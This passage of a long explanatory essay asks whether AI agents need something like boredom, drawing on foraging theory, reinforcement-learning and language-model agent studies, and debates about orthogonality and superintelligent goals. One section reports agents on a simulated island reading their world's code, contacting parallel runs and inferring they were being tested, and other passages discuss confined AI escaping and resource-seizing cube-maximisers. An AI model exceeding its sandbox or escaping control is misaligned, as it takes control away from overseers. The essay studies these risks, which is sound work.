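| Minutes at the source | Yield in the last minute | Total yield | Average per minute, including travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 4.5 |
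| 3 | 6 | 24 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 30 | 4.3 |

The average peaks at 4.8 after three minutes, so the agent should leave then. A fourth minute would yield only 4 and pull the average down. If the next source were 4 minutes away, the average would peak at 3.5 after four minutes, so a longer journey makes it worth staying longer.

An agent could follow this rule perfectly with a timer set to three minutes. The timer affects what the agent does but doesn't track anything about the source, so it isn't a boredom-like signal. Switching at the right times therefore doesn't show that an agent has such a signal.

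The timer works only because the sources are all alike. If the agent comes to an unusually poor source that yields 2 in the first minute, the timer keeps it there for another two minutes. An agent that compares each minute's yield with its usual average of 4.8 would leave at once. The argument is therefore right that uncertainty gives an agent a reason to monitor its returns.

### Copies and the cost of running them

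Unlike a bird, which can be in only one bush at a time, a program can run as several copies at once. One copy could check references while another worked on the index. A spare copy could also watch the drifting option in Agrawal and colleagues' example, so the main copy would never become uncertain about that option or have to stop work to look at it.

Each copy still needs processor time, which has other uses. Suppose there are plenty of sources like the one above, and the program can start a new copy at any of them without travelling. If a minute of processor time is worth 5 units elsewhere, each copy should stop after three minutes, because the fourth minute would yield only 4 units. If it is worth 1 unit elsewhere, each copy should stay for all five minutes. Copies should therefore stay longer when processor time is worth less elsewhere, but staying still has an opportunity cost.

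Copying may also move the decision to another part of the system. If a separate scheduling program starts and stops the copies, the copies don't need a boredom-like signal, though the scheduler might.

Some tasks don't allow this kind of escape, because there is only one robot arm or each step depends on the last. Wispinski and colleagues trained each of their agents in 16 simulated worlds at once. The agent still had only one body in each world, so it had to learn when to leave.

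### What training produces

Wispinski and colleagues tested whether reward alone would teach agents to leave on time. Their 12 agents moved around a flat field with two half-spheres on it. An agent earned a reward while inside a half-sphere, but the reward shrank by about 1% with each step. Entering one half-sphere restored the other to its full value. The colour of each half-sphere showed how much reward was left. The researchers programmed no signal for leaving.

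After 120 million steps of training, the agents left a source after about 122 steps on average, about 16 steps later than the theorem recommends. The training method gave less weight to later rewards, which made the journey to a fresh source less attractive. Once the researchers allowed for that, the agents' average was within one step of the best time. The agents also stayed about 10 steps longer for every extra metre between the half-spheres.

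Training for reward doesn't always work this well. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) compared three learning methods on a similar task. DreamerV2, which learns a model of its world and practises on events simulated by that model, stayed for close to the optimal time given by the theorem in most of the layouts. PPO, which learns by trial and error without such a model, stayed much too long. It stayed longest when the two sources were closest together, when it should have left soonest. R2D2, which also has no world model, did not learn the task.

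A world model may make efficient leaving quicker to learn without being necessary for it. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient leaving depends on anticipating what will happen, not just on maximising reward. But Wispinski and colleagues' agents had no world model either, and they left at nearly the right time. They trained for about 80 times as many steps as Fonseca and colleagues' agents and used a different learning method. Fonseca and colleagues also did not tune their own method's settings.

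Even DreamerV2 did not plan its whole stay. During training it simulated 15 steps ahead, but the best stay lasted about 24 steps in the layout with the shortest journey. Beyond 15 steps, it relied on a learned estimate of future reward. This supports the premise that agents need shortcuts, but the shortcut was a general estimate of value, not a separate signal that the current source was yielding too little.

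None of these agents had to look for information, since the next source was always as good as the last. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether training only for reward also leads to exploration. They trained a language model to choose among three virtual slot machines whose odds changed after a number of rounds. A score of 0 meant chance performance, and 1 meant always choosing the best machine.

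When the odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, the model scored 0.70, while Thompson sampling, a standard method designed to balance exploring and exploiting, scored 0.61. The model's score fell to 0.33 when the odds lasted three rounds on average, and to about 0 when they changed every round. The score was also about 0 when the model's memory held only 32 symbols instead of 1,024.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration emerges only if situations recur and the agent can remember them. The argument for a boredom-like signal needs both conditions too, because without them the agent couldn't later use the information it gathers. However, their scores measure reward rather than exploration. When the odds change every round, no strategy can beat chance, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the model had stopped exploring.

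The model still explored the slot machines when its training gave no weight to future rounds, so it can't have learned to explore because information pays off later. It chose almost at random at first and more consistently as it gained experience. Rentschler and Roberts suggest it was in effect choosing at random whenever it was unsure. In a maze-like game, where finding the goal took several steps, giving no weight to future rounds in training lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

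This pattern is roughly the reverse of boredom, which makes a person more inclined to try something else the longer she continues with one activity. The difference makes sense because the odds stayed the same for many rounds, so the model would have gained little by rechecking a machine it had rejected. An agent is more likely to need something resembling boredom if its alternatives behave like the drifting option.

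### What would reveal a signal

These experiments suggest that agents can learn to leave on time if doing so is rewarded, but not what inside the agent makes it leave. To show that it is a boredom-like signal, researchers would have to find a variable in the trained network that meets four conditions:

- It rises when an activity yields less reward or information, even if the time spent on the activity is the same.
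- It predicts when the agent will leave.
- Raising it artificially makes the agent leave sooner, and lowering it makes the agent stay longer.
- It does all this in many kinds of task, including some that the researchers did not use to find it.

In the agent that Wispinski and colleagues describe in detail, activity in part of the network's memory predicted when the agent would leave a half-sphere. This activity rose during each visit, faster before early departures than before late ones, and seemed to reach a similar level just before the agent left. Cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of macaques behave in much the same way.

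But the reward shrank identically on every visit, so differences in yield can't explain why the activity rose faster on some visits than others. The activity might have reflected time, or the agent's movement towards the edge. The researchers did not alter the activity to see whether the agent would leave sooner, and they studied only one task. They caution that the agents may have decided when to leave in some other way.

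Researchers can alter such variables in language models by "steering", which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 20 behaviours taken mostly from human personality scales, including lack of perseverance, or giving up on tedious work. To find the pattern for each behaviour, they compared a model's activity on reasons for acting that way and on reasons for doing the opposite.

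Averaged over seven models and all 20 behaviours, steering could raise the share of choices that fitted a behaviour from 21% to 83%, or lower it to 10%. Patterns found in scenarios about what the model itself would do also worked when the model gave advice or carried out a task. When Liu and colleagues derived the patterns from final answers instead of reasons, the pattern for lack of perseverance tended to produce general laziness or novelty-seeking.

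So an internal pattern can make a model choose to quit. But Liu and colleagues built the pattern from a human trait, and the models mostly chose between descriptions of two courses of action instead of working through a long, dull task. The experiment doesn't show that the pattern gets stronger as work becomes dull, or that it normally makes models stop.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compared a model's ordinary internal activity with the effects of steering. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. When they then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, it tended to prefer those that activated the "blissful" pattern and reject those that activated the "hostile"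 one.

Steering had matching effects. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo rating by an average of 212 points. In chess, a lead of that size means an expected score of about 77%. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered the rating by 303 points. Across 35 emotions, the patterns that best predicted the model's preferences also tended to change them most.

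"Bored" is one of the 171 emotions. For its pattern to count as a boredom-like signal, it would have to strengthen as a task yielded less and make the model more likely to stop. These patterns represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, which may be the user's or a story character's, so a strong "bored" pattern would not be enough. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state belonging to the model, though the model may be able to reconstruct one from earlier text when needed.

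A language model could also acquire such a signal for a reason outside the four premises. Sofroniew and colleagues think the emotion patterns come largely from learning to predict human writing, which describes many bored people putting down their work. A model might therefore imitate boredom even if leaving tasks never helped it during training, and the imitated boredom might suit its circumstances badly.

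### Would a superintelligence get bored?

The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou (2020) thinks advanced machines will probably get bored, and that this could be dangerous. In *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, an opinion article for Scientific American, he argues that autonomous learners need boredom because without it they would get stuck, perhaps learning the same fact over and over. He also points out that bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might want more and more engagement without getting more opportunities for it. He argues that if people confined it for safety, they would also have to keep it entertained.

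The University of Louisville's *Philosophy of the blasé* (2025) reports that Elpidorou considers boredom possible for some future autonomous systems, though he doesn't claim that machines will necessarily be bored.

His argument seems to use "boredom" in two senses. If it means whatever gets an agent out of an unproductive situation, autonomous learners do need it, but a timer or a comparison of returns might be enough, and neither gives a machine a motive to start fires. If it means the restless dissatisfaction that people feel, human misbehaviour is relevant, but he hasn't shown that a machine would need to be in that state. Bieleke and colleagues found that even in people, the urge to escape boredom is related about equally to good and bad ways of dealing with it.

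Human boredom may also reflect human needs, since people seem to want variety for its own sake and often dislike having nothing to occupy their minds. A program that plans delivery routes, by contrast, might explore only to find better routes. It could test new ones for months and then use the best one every day, checking occasionally whether the roads had changed. More intelligence might even make it explore less, because it could work out more without trying things. If it had no deliveries to plan, it could wait.

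This reply depends on how the machine works. Developers could penalise a machine for familiarity or train it to imitate restless people, and confinement might then produce the behaviour Elpidorou fears. A machine that isn't bored could also try to escape because it expects to achieve more outside. Entertainment wouldn't remove that motive unless it also served the machine's goals.

Whether such a machine would feel anything is a separate question. Elpidorou holds that any system with the right function is bored, but under Eastwood and colleagues' definition, finding a variable that meets the four conditions would not be enough to show that the system is bored. Sofroniew and colleagues say their results do not show that the model has any subjective experience.

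## What do language-model agents do when a task is dull or missing?

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act over many steps. Researchers can give one a tedious job, or no job at all, and read everything it writes. Deciding what would count as boredom is harder. An agent may say it is bored, change activity, or change activity specifically because little is left to learn.

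Suppose an agent has to check six hundred references. It might write that the work is tedious, then check the whole list with the same care. It might stop after every fifty references to tidy its notes, regardless of how the checking was going. Or it might read closely while it kept finding new kinds of error, then write a program to check the rest once it stopped finding them. A boredom-like signal has to respond to how much the activity yields, and only the third behavior does.

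### What models say about dull work

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five models from the GPT-4o generation to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The type of task accounted for 68% of the variation in the ratings. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive tasks tended to get low ones. One model said it was not motivated to count from one to a billion because the task was repetitive and would take a long time.

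These ratings were stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two ratings of the same task. They also predicted what the models chose in separate sessions, when the researchers offered them two tasks and told them to pick one and do it. A 10-point lead in the ratings roughly tripled GPT-4o's odds of choosing a task, but raised Llama 3.1's by only about a fifth. The models never had to do the tasks they chose, because the researchers stopped each run once the model had named one.

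A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that a task is dull. No model could count to a billion in one answer, and the explanations for low ratings also mentioned tasks that were illegal or beyond the model's abilities. A better test would compare tasks that differ only in tedium, such as copying out two references and copying out ten.

The models may have learned from human writing which tasks people like. Nahum and colleagues had 162 people judge how motivating 60 of the tasks would be for either a typical human or a typical AI system. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the judgments about humans and at 0.39 with those about AI. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they cannot physically do. People thought a human would be keen to do this but an AI would not.

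The researchers could also lower a model's motivation by describing a task as pointless. When they said that one of two tasks was futile, the models chose it only about 12% of the time, compared with 50% without the description. When they called a task meaningless, the models wrote shorter answers, which GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated as showing less effort. This resembles Westgate and Wilson's finding that people were more bored by a task when it earned nothing for charity. But in the futility message, the researchers also told the models there was no point in trying hard, so models that put in less effort may just have been following instructions.

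People normally get more bored the longer they continue a task, but the study can't show whether the models also grew more reluctant. After each task, the models rated their motivation to do a similar one. These ratings correlated at 0.71 with the ratings from before the task, but a correlation doesn't show whether motivation fell. To find out, researchers could have a model do the same kind of task fifty times in one session and rate its motivation after each.

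Agents also write about such states without being asked. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) studied Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. An agent called DuckBot posted that a day of chatting there had exhausted it. Another, Dominus, replied that it had just had the same experience, though it couldn't tell whether this was real or sophisticated pattern-matching. Around the same time, Dominus posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Lewis thinks the reflective tone on the site comes mainly from the files agents read when they start up, which by default tell an agent that it is "becoming someone". If so, the talk of exhaustion reflects those files, and talk of boredom could too.

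### Thirty hours on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) at MIT tested what agents do when nobody gives them a task. They ran 13 agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, each controlling a body on its own simulated island. Each island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received written descriptions of where everything was, and they could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. The opening message was only "Begin", and there was no score and no way to win.

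Each run lasted 30 hours. At the end of every hour, the researchers cleared the agent's conversation and reset the island. The agent kept only its own files, which included a diary and a list of what it had learned.

The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures on the ground, invented sports and ran experiments. One agent used the ring as a basketball hoop and later set up ten cubes as bowling pins. When it threw the ring too hard and lost it in the sea, it built a heart of cubes as a memorial. Another agent recorded fifty juggling catches in a row, then checked and found that the cube had never been in the air. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, the island's highest point, and four built a column at least ten blocks high.

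Some of the experiments were careful. One agent noticed that a block flew unusually high if the agent jumped before throwing it. It guessed that the agent's velocity was added to the block's, so a block thrown while the agent was falling should rise less than usual. It tested this and was right. The researchers hadn't known about this rule because an AI coding program had added it when writing the simulator's code.

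Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour has four marks of play. The agents made up their own rules, returned to old activities in new forms, pretended objects were other things, and pursued goals that served no further purpose. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

The agents also learned things they could use later. The researchers gave each of the 13 agents an hour on a new island with an assigned goal, and compared them with 13 newcomers that had the same model but empty memory files.

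| Assigned goal | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Build towers five blocks high | 8 of 13 agents built more than two | 2 of 13 agents built more than two |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 agents failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | about the same | about the same |

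The model had not changed, so the difference had to come from the files. To confirm this, the researchers erased every mention of one trick from one agent's files. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough produces more cubes. After the trick was erased, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other goals stayed the same.

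The newcomers had no experience of the island, so the comparison doesn't show that free play teaches more than assigned work. To test that, the researchers would need a third group that had spent 30 hours on assigned tasks.

### What kept the agents busy

The agents changed activity often, and evidently they didn't need to be told that they were easily bored to do so. Their original instructions included a file describing the agent's character, which said, "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." The researchers ran five more agents without the file and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

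The character file wasn't enough to produce variety either. The researchers gave it to five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five running on Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. These agents did far less. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, none of the Kimi agents recorded laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing their own files. Each model ran inside its own company's coding program, which may account for some of the difference.

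The models often ended their turn as if they had finished, and each time they received the automatic reply, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A bored person in an empty room needs no such prompt, because wanting something to do is part of being bored. An agent that stops until prompted has shown no sign of wanting anything. All of the agents received these messages, including the five without the character file, so the study doesn't show what any agent would have done without them.

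In runs without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Even with resets, some agents had idle spells. One built a spiral galaxy out of cubes, wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, and then answered several prompts in a row with only a full stop.

Resets helped even though they left the agents' knowledge in place, which suggests that the agents went idle because of the long conversation rather than because they had learned all they could. Sending one full stop after another achieves nothing, so if these agents had a boredom-like signal, it was too weak to get them out of the loop. The evidence is informal. The researchers mention the loops to explain why they used resets, and give no figures. Each reset also put the cubes back in place, which may have given the agents something to do.

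The resets may have caused some of the variety. One agent laid out a new picture in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. At the start of each hour, it read the list of what it had already made and picked something new. Another agent did much the same in the second half of its run, moving from a sundial and a star to the constellations. Each picture disappeared when the hour ended, so the reset acted like the forager's timer, and neither agent needed a boredom-like signal to move on.

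The agent made its own rule of choosing something new, which resembles a bonus for untried options. But by the twentieth picture, it could learn little about the island from another arrangement of the same cubes, and it still had a great deal to learn about climbing. It gave up climbing because its notes listed as "verified" that jumping was useless for getting onto platforms, and advised against wasting time on it. The notes were wrong, since the other agents climbed by jumping. If the agent had returned to climbing now and then, it might have found the mistake.

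### Agents with only their notes

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents much less to do than the island agents had. They could save and read notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered briefly. Szeider's instructions were that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent began each cycle with a note it had written at the end of the previous one. Szeider tested six models from 2025, with three runs each.

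The 18 runs followed three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project. For example, one agent running on OpenAI's o3 designed a search method based on the scent trails of ants, wrote a program for it and looked for bugs. In four, the agent ran experiments on itself. One agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly predicted what it would do first in the next cycle. In the remaining seven, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

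The pattern an agent followed depended heavily on its model. All six runs with OpenAI's two models produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns most plausibly come from the human writing the models were trained on. If boredom had driven the agents to seek something to do, we might expect their choices to depend more on what they had already tried and less on which company had trained them.

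None of the agents complained about their limits or asked for more abilities. This is only weak evidence that they weren't bored, because ten cycles is a short time. The instructions also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that kept busy was following its instructions.

Szeider's system had something like an artificial boredom signal. It compared the notes from different cycles and warned the agent when they became too similar, though the agent could ignore the warning. Such a warning tracks repetition rather than learning, so it would also interrupt an agent that was making steady progress on one problem. The warning rarely appeared within ten cycles, so the study can't show whether it helped.

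The same study gives a reason to distrust what models say about their inner states. Szeider had all six models read the record of each run as if it were their own and rate, from 1 to 10, how much experience the agent in it had. The ratings agreed poorly, and a single record could receive anything from 1 to 9. GPT-5 and o3 gave low ratings to nearly every record, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 usually gave high ones. A model's statement that it is bored could likewise depend heavily on how its developers trained it.

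### Moving on from what one has mastered

People often leave a task once they have mastered it. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game that let them do this. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions to attempt, then chose the ingredients and learned whether they had worked. Each potion required two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Afterwards, players took a surprise test on all six potions. Nobody had offered them anything for learning the recipes.

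The researchers ran each model 50 times. The table gives averages.

| Player | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn | Correct recipe during free choice | Correct recipe on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

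GPT-5 typically found one recipe and brewed that potion for the rest of the game. Its median score on the test was 17%, the score for knowing one potion out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive, but it kept attempting a potion it couldn't make. A two-ingredient potion had only 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion had 24, so a player who tried them in order would have succeeded long before turn 144.

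An agent rewarded for learning progress, like Schmidhuber's controller, would have abandoned both GPT-5's potion, because there was nothing more to learn, and Claude's, because it was not improving.

GPT-5's choice may not have been a mistake, though. If a player values only successful potions and expects no test, the value of information from a second recipe is close to zero. People learned the other recipes anyway, perhaps out of curiosity or boredom with the first potion, but the study didn't measure either.

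Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in how often it repeated a potion. When the researchers had it reason step by step before choosing, it repeated its last potion only 30% of the time and more often worked through the whole set in turn. Molinaro and colleagues suggest that it found the recipes sooner and so had more turns left to practise them. Gemini therefore left potions it had mastered, but cycling through six potions whose recipes it already knew taught it nothing new. A general preference for variety would explain this behaviour as well as a response to learning would.

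Reasoning did not have this effect on every model. It made GPT-5 even more repetitive, and the model chose the same potion 98% of the time. Telling GPT-5 to act like the students in the original experiment made little difference. The main experiment used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but the researchers reached the same conclusions with the newer GPT-5.4, which played the same on-screen version of the game as people had.

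Claude Opus 4.7 did much better than this on the island. When one agent found that throwing the rock produced cubes, it threw the rock three more times to make sure, and later used the extra cubes to spell its name. It stopped testing at about the point where another throw would have taught it little. This is the best example in these studies of an agent moving on because little was left to learn, but it is a single episode, and the agent may have moved on only because it had thought of something to build.

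To find out, researchers could copy the method that Geana and colleagues used with people, and vary how much there is to learn. They could make three islands that look the same. On the first, the number of cubes that come out of the rock would depend on the angle of the throw, in a way the agent could learn. On the second, the number would always be the same, and on the third it would be random. The average number of cubes should be equal on all three, so that reward couldn't explain the results. The agents should have no character file, no messages telling them to continue and no resets during the test. If they leave the rock sooner on the second and third islands, they are responding to how much they can learn. If they stay equally long on all three, something else makes them change activity.

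### Noticing something better

A signal to leave an activity does little for an agent that overlooks the alternatives. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents notice a better option while they are working. They took three standard sets of computer tasks and placed a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. The solution might, for example, be in a file called "solution" in the agent's working folder.

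On command-line tasks, the three models tested came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was much larger on everyday tasks such as managing email, where a help page described a command that would return the complete solution. The model gpt-oss-120b saw that page in 97.5% of its runs but used the command in 0.5%.

The researchers had another model read the agents' reasoning, and it found no case in which an agent avoided the solution because it suspected cheating or a trap. Such a suspicion could have been a good reason to leave the file alone, but the agents usually never mentioned the solution in their reasoning. They were able to use it, and did so much more often when the researchers put it in the instructions.

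On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it came across when it reasoned little and 46% when it reasoned a lot. Agents given a special tool for editing files completed more tasks but were less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing and spent less time looking around. Engländer and colleagues also tried three ways of training a model to act on such discoveries, and none worked.

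These agents were in the middle of tasks they could still make progress on, so we wouldn't expect them to be bored. The results matter because boredom would also have to make an agent more responsive to other things, as adaptive gain theory says happens when animals lose interest in a task. Without that change, an agent that lost interest might just stop, or go round in circles as the idle agents on the island did.

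The island agents seem to have been better at following up surprises, perhaps because they had no assigned task to hold their attention. But they also ran on a different and probably more capable model, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. Researchers could plant the same surprise for two copies of one model, give only one of them a task, and see which investigates it.

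### Where self-directed play is safe

Cloos and colleagues suggest that a period of play could prepare agents for later work, much as childhood does for people. They also warn that an agent that chooses its own activities may follow instructions less reliably and be harder to control. They compare it to a child, who should be free to play in some places but has to do as she is told in others. They think an agent should not improvise when it controls a car on the road or a robot in a factory.

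The researchers recommend building places for agents to play, with extra monitoring and containment. Their island was one such place. Each agent ran in a sealed-off part of a computer with no internet access and could reach only its own files and island. The researchers recorded everything and could replay it later.

The researchers added the seal after early runs in which some agents read the program code that defined their world and others found parallel runs of the experiment and began interacting with them. Some worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were the subjects of an experiment, and started keeping notes on what it might be testing. Nobody had told them to look for any of this. An agent that explores whatever it can reach may go beyond the environment its designers intended.

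## Would boredom make an intelligent agent abandon its final goal?

An agent that stops stacking cubes and starts throwing rocks has changed only its task. Some people expect boredom to change a very capable machine's final goal as well. If a company accidentally built a superintelligence that wanted only to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible, these people would expect it to tire of cubes eventually and find something better to want. That would be a relief, because a machine that wanted only cubes might take metal, energy and land that people need.

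At its strongest, the argument is:

1. A capable agent needs a boredom-like signal, or it will get stuck in unproductive activities.
2. The signal lowers the value of whatever the agent keeps repeating.
3. Pursuing one simple goal forever is repetition.
4. So a capable agent will come to value that goal less, and will eventually replace it.

An agent with limited time needs some way to tell when to move on, though a boredom-like signal isn't the only one. Researchers have built agents that receive less reward from a route the more often they take it. The weakest premise in the argument that boredom would make an agent abandon its final goal is that pursuing one goal forever is repetitive.

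### Partial defences

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They describe the boredom argument as a common objection in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, on the book's website. Several writers have made similar arguments without defending all of it.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence and a person's moods, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* finding this far-fetched even at the time. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess, beat the world champion. This refuted the claim that the best chess players must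 have general intelligence, but didn't show whether a machine with general intelligence would get bored with chess.

In a Scientific American article, Elpidorou argues that autonomous learners need boredom, but he doesn't claim that bored machines would give up their final goals.

### Intelligence and final goals

The usual reply to the boredom argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defines in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and use that skill only to count the grains of sand on a beach.

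Bostrom argues that an agent can have an absurd goal and still reason well. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning how to get what he wants.

Armstrong points out in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent, for example, won't stay intelligent for long. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. Anyone who still denies the thesis for some goal must believe, among other things, that a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve that goal. Boredom gives no reason to believe this.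 A factory can make the same bottle caps for decades even if every worker finds the job tedious, because managers can rotate shifts and hire replacements.

*Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, separates a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. The weak version is that an agent with a goal like making paperclips is possible. The strong version adds that such an agent need not be inefficient, convoluted or bad at reflecting on itself. The boredom argument is best read as a challenge to the strong version. If every capable agent needs a signal that turns it against whatever it repeats, then an agent that keeps making cubes would need an extra part to protect its goal from that signal.

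The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it allows an intelligent machine to drift from one final goal to another. Bostrom argues separately that such a machine would try to keep its final goal. Suppose a machine whose final goal is to make cubes considers switching to spheres. It predicts that it would then make fewer cubes, and since it judges the change by its current goal, it rejects the change. Bostrom stresses that this applies only to final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns.

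He also lists exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal so that trading partners will trust it, to please others who care what it wants, or because it already wants to become compassionate. It might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. People sometimes change their final goals knowingly too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. He doesn't list boredom, but it could lead to an exception if the agent already wanted variety for its own sake.

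### A mind obsessed with pi

One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence that values only calculating the digits of pi. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated this example in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, which studied the safety of advanced AI, and Ben Goertzel chaired a company trying to build it.

Goertzel accepted that a superintelligence with the final goal of calculating pi may be possible in principle, but he doubted that anyone would get one in practice. Calculating pi doesn't require superintelligence, so he thought the machine would probably "wind up pursuing some different, less idiotic goal." He proposed that intelligence and final goals are closely linked in the real world, even if they could be separate in theory. This is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which doesn't imply that every combination of intelligence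 and final goal is equally likely or equally easy to build.

Muehlhauser asked why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it, when the system had a reason to keep that goal. Goertzel replied that a superhuman mind might not be optimising anything. He suggested that thinking of it as an optimiser might be like a dog thinking of a human as an "eating and mating power." He may be right, but this doesn't explain how a machine with a goal would come to drop it.

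Readers commenting on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* argued about what Goertzel had meant. One took him to be suggesting that a superintelligence would get bored, and called pi "a horrible example". People with no special commitment to pi have spent their lives proving theorems about it, inventing faster ways to calculate it and building computers to do it. Another reader objected that Goertzel hadn't mentioned boredom. A milder reading was that the machine's makers or a government might shut it down and build something more useful, in which case the machine would not have given up on pi.

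The mathematicians' example shows that a simple subject can provide varied work, but a machine that wanted only digits of pi would have less variety. It would have reason to look for faster algorithms and build better computers, but not to draw pictures of pi or write books about it. Once it had the best algorithm it could find, it might run that algorithm indefinitely. The fact that we would find this dull doesn't give the machine a reason to stop.

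### Titanium cubes and the human taste for novelty

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the boredom argument by saying that an AI will not experience boredom by default, and that if it did, different things would bore it. In *Orthogonality*, another page on the book's website, they compare the cube-making machine to a person who sells titanium cubes to feed her family. She may find the cubes boring, but she won't stop making them unless she can earn as much some other way. She does what will feed her family, just as the machine does what will produce the most cubes. The machine could understand that people find cubes boring, and could also pass an ethics exam, and still go on making cubes.

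The comparison shows that an agent can notice that a task is dull and still keep doing it. The comparison is weaker if the seller also wants an interesting life. She might then take a slightly worse-paid job that she enjoys more, because her family's income is not the only thing she wants for its own sake. The machine differs only because cubes are its only final goal.

The claim that AI won't experience boredom by default is also less certain for systems that learn from human writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, has an internal pattern for "bored", although nobody has shown that this pattern makes it abandon dull work.

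In earlier essays, Yudkowsky thought that evolution gave people boredom because it made them explore, but that people now want novelty for its own sake, just as they enjoy sex even when they use contraception. He considers boredom one of the most important human values, and one that an alien or a machine might lack. A machine without it would still have to balance exploring against exploiting, but it could do a lot of research at first and then use the best method it had found over and over.

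*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes how evolution produces values of this kind. A bitter taste can make an animal spit out poisonous berries before they kill it. The taste is a "vicarious selector", an internal stand-in for natural selection. Such stand-ins are imperfect, and the animal may also spit out bitter berries that are safe. Boredom fits this description well, since it can make a person leave a repetitive activity even when nothing better is available.

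What counts as repetition also depends on the mind. Yudkowsky points out that people don't want to get bored with breathing, which hardly varies, but would get bored with a video game that repeated one level in slightly different colours. The new colours might be enough to keep an alien interested. So a machine might not class its millionth cube as repetition.

Some critics of Yudkowsky reply that nearly all agents with goals would develop boredom because it helps them achieve their goals, since getting stuck is a common way to fail. But this doesn't imply that an agent would abandon its final goal. One critic's own example is a gold-mining machine that would get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging for gold.

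### A cube-maker that leaves its method

Suppose a machine makes 100 cubes an hour. It could try a new method that is equally likely to make 40 or 140 cubes an hour. One hour is enough to find out which.

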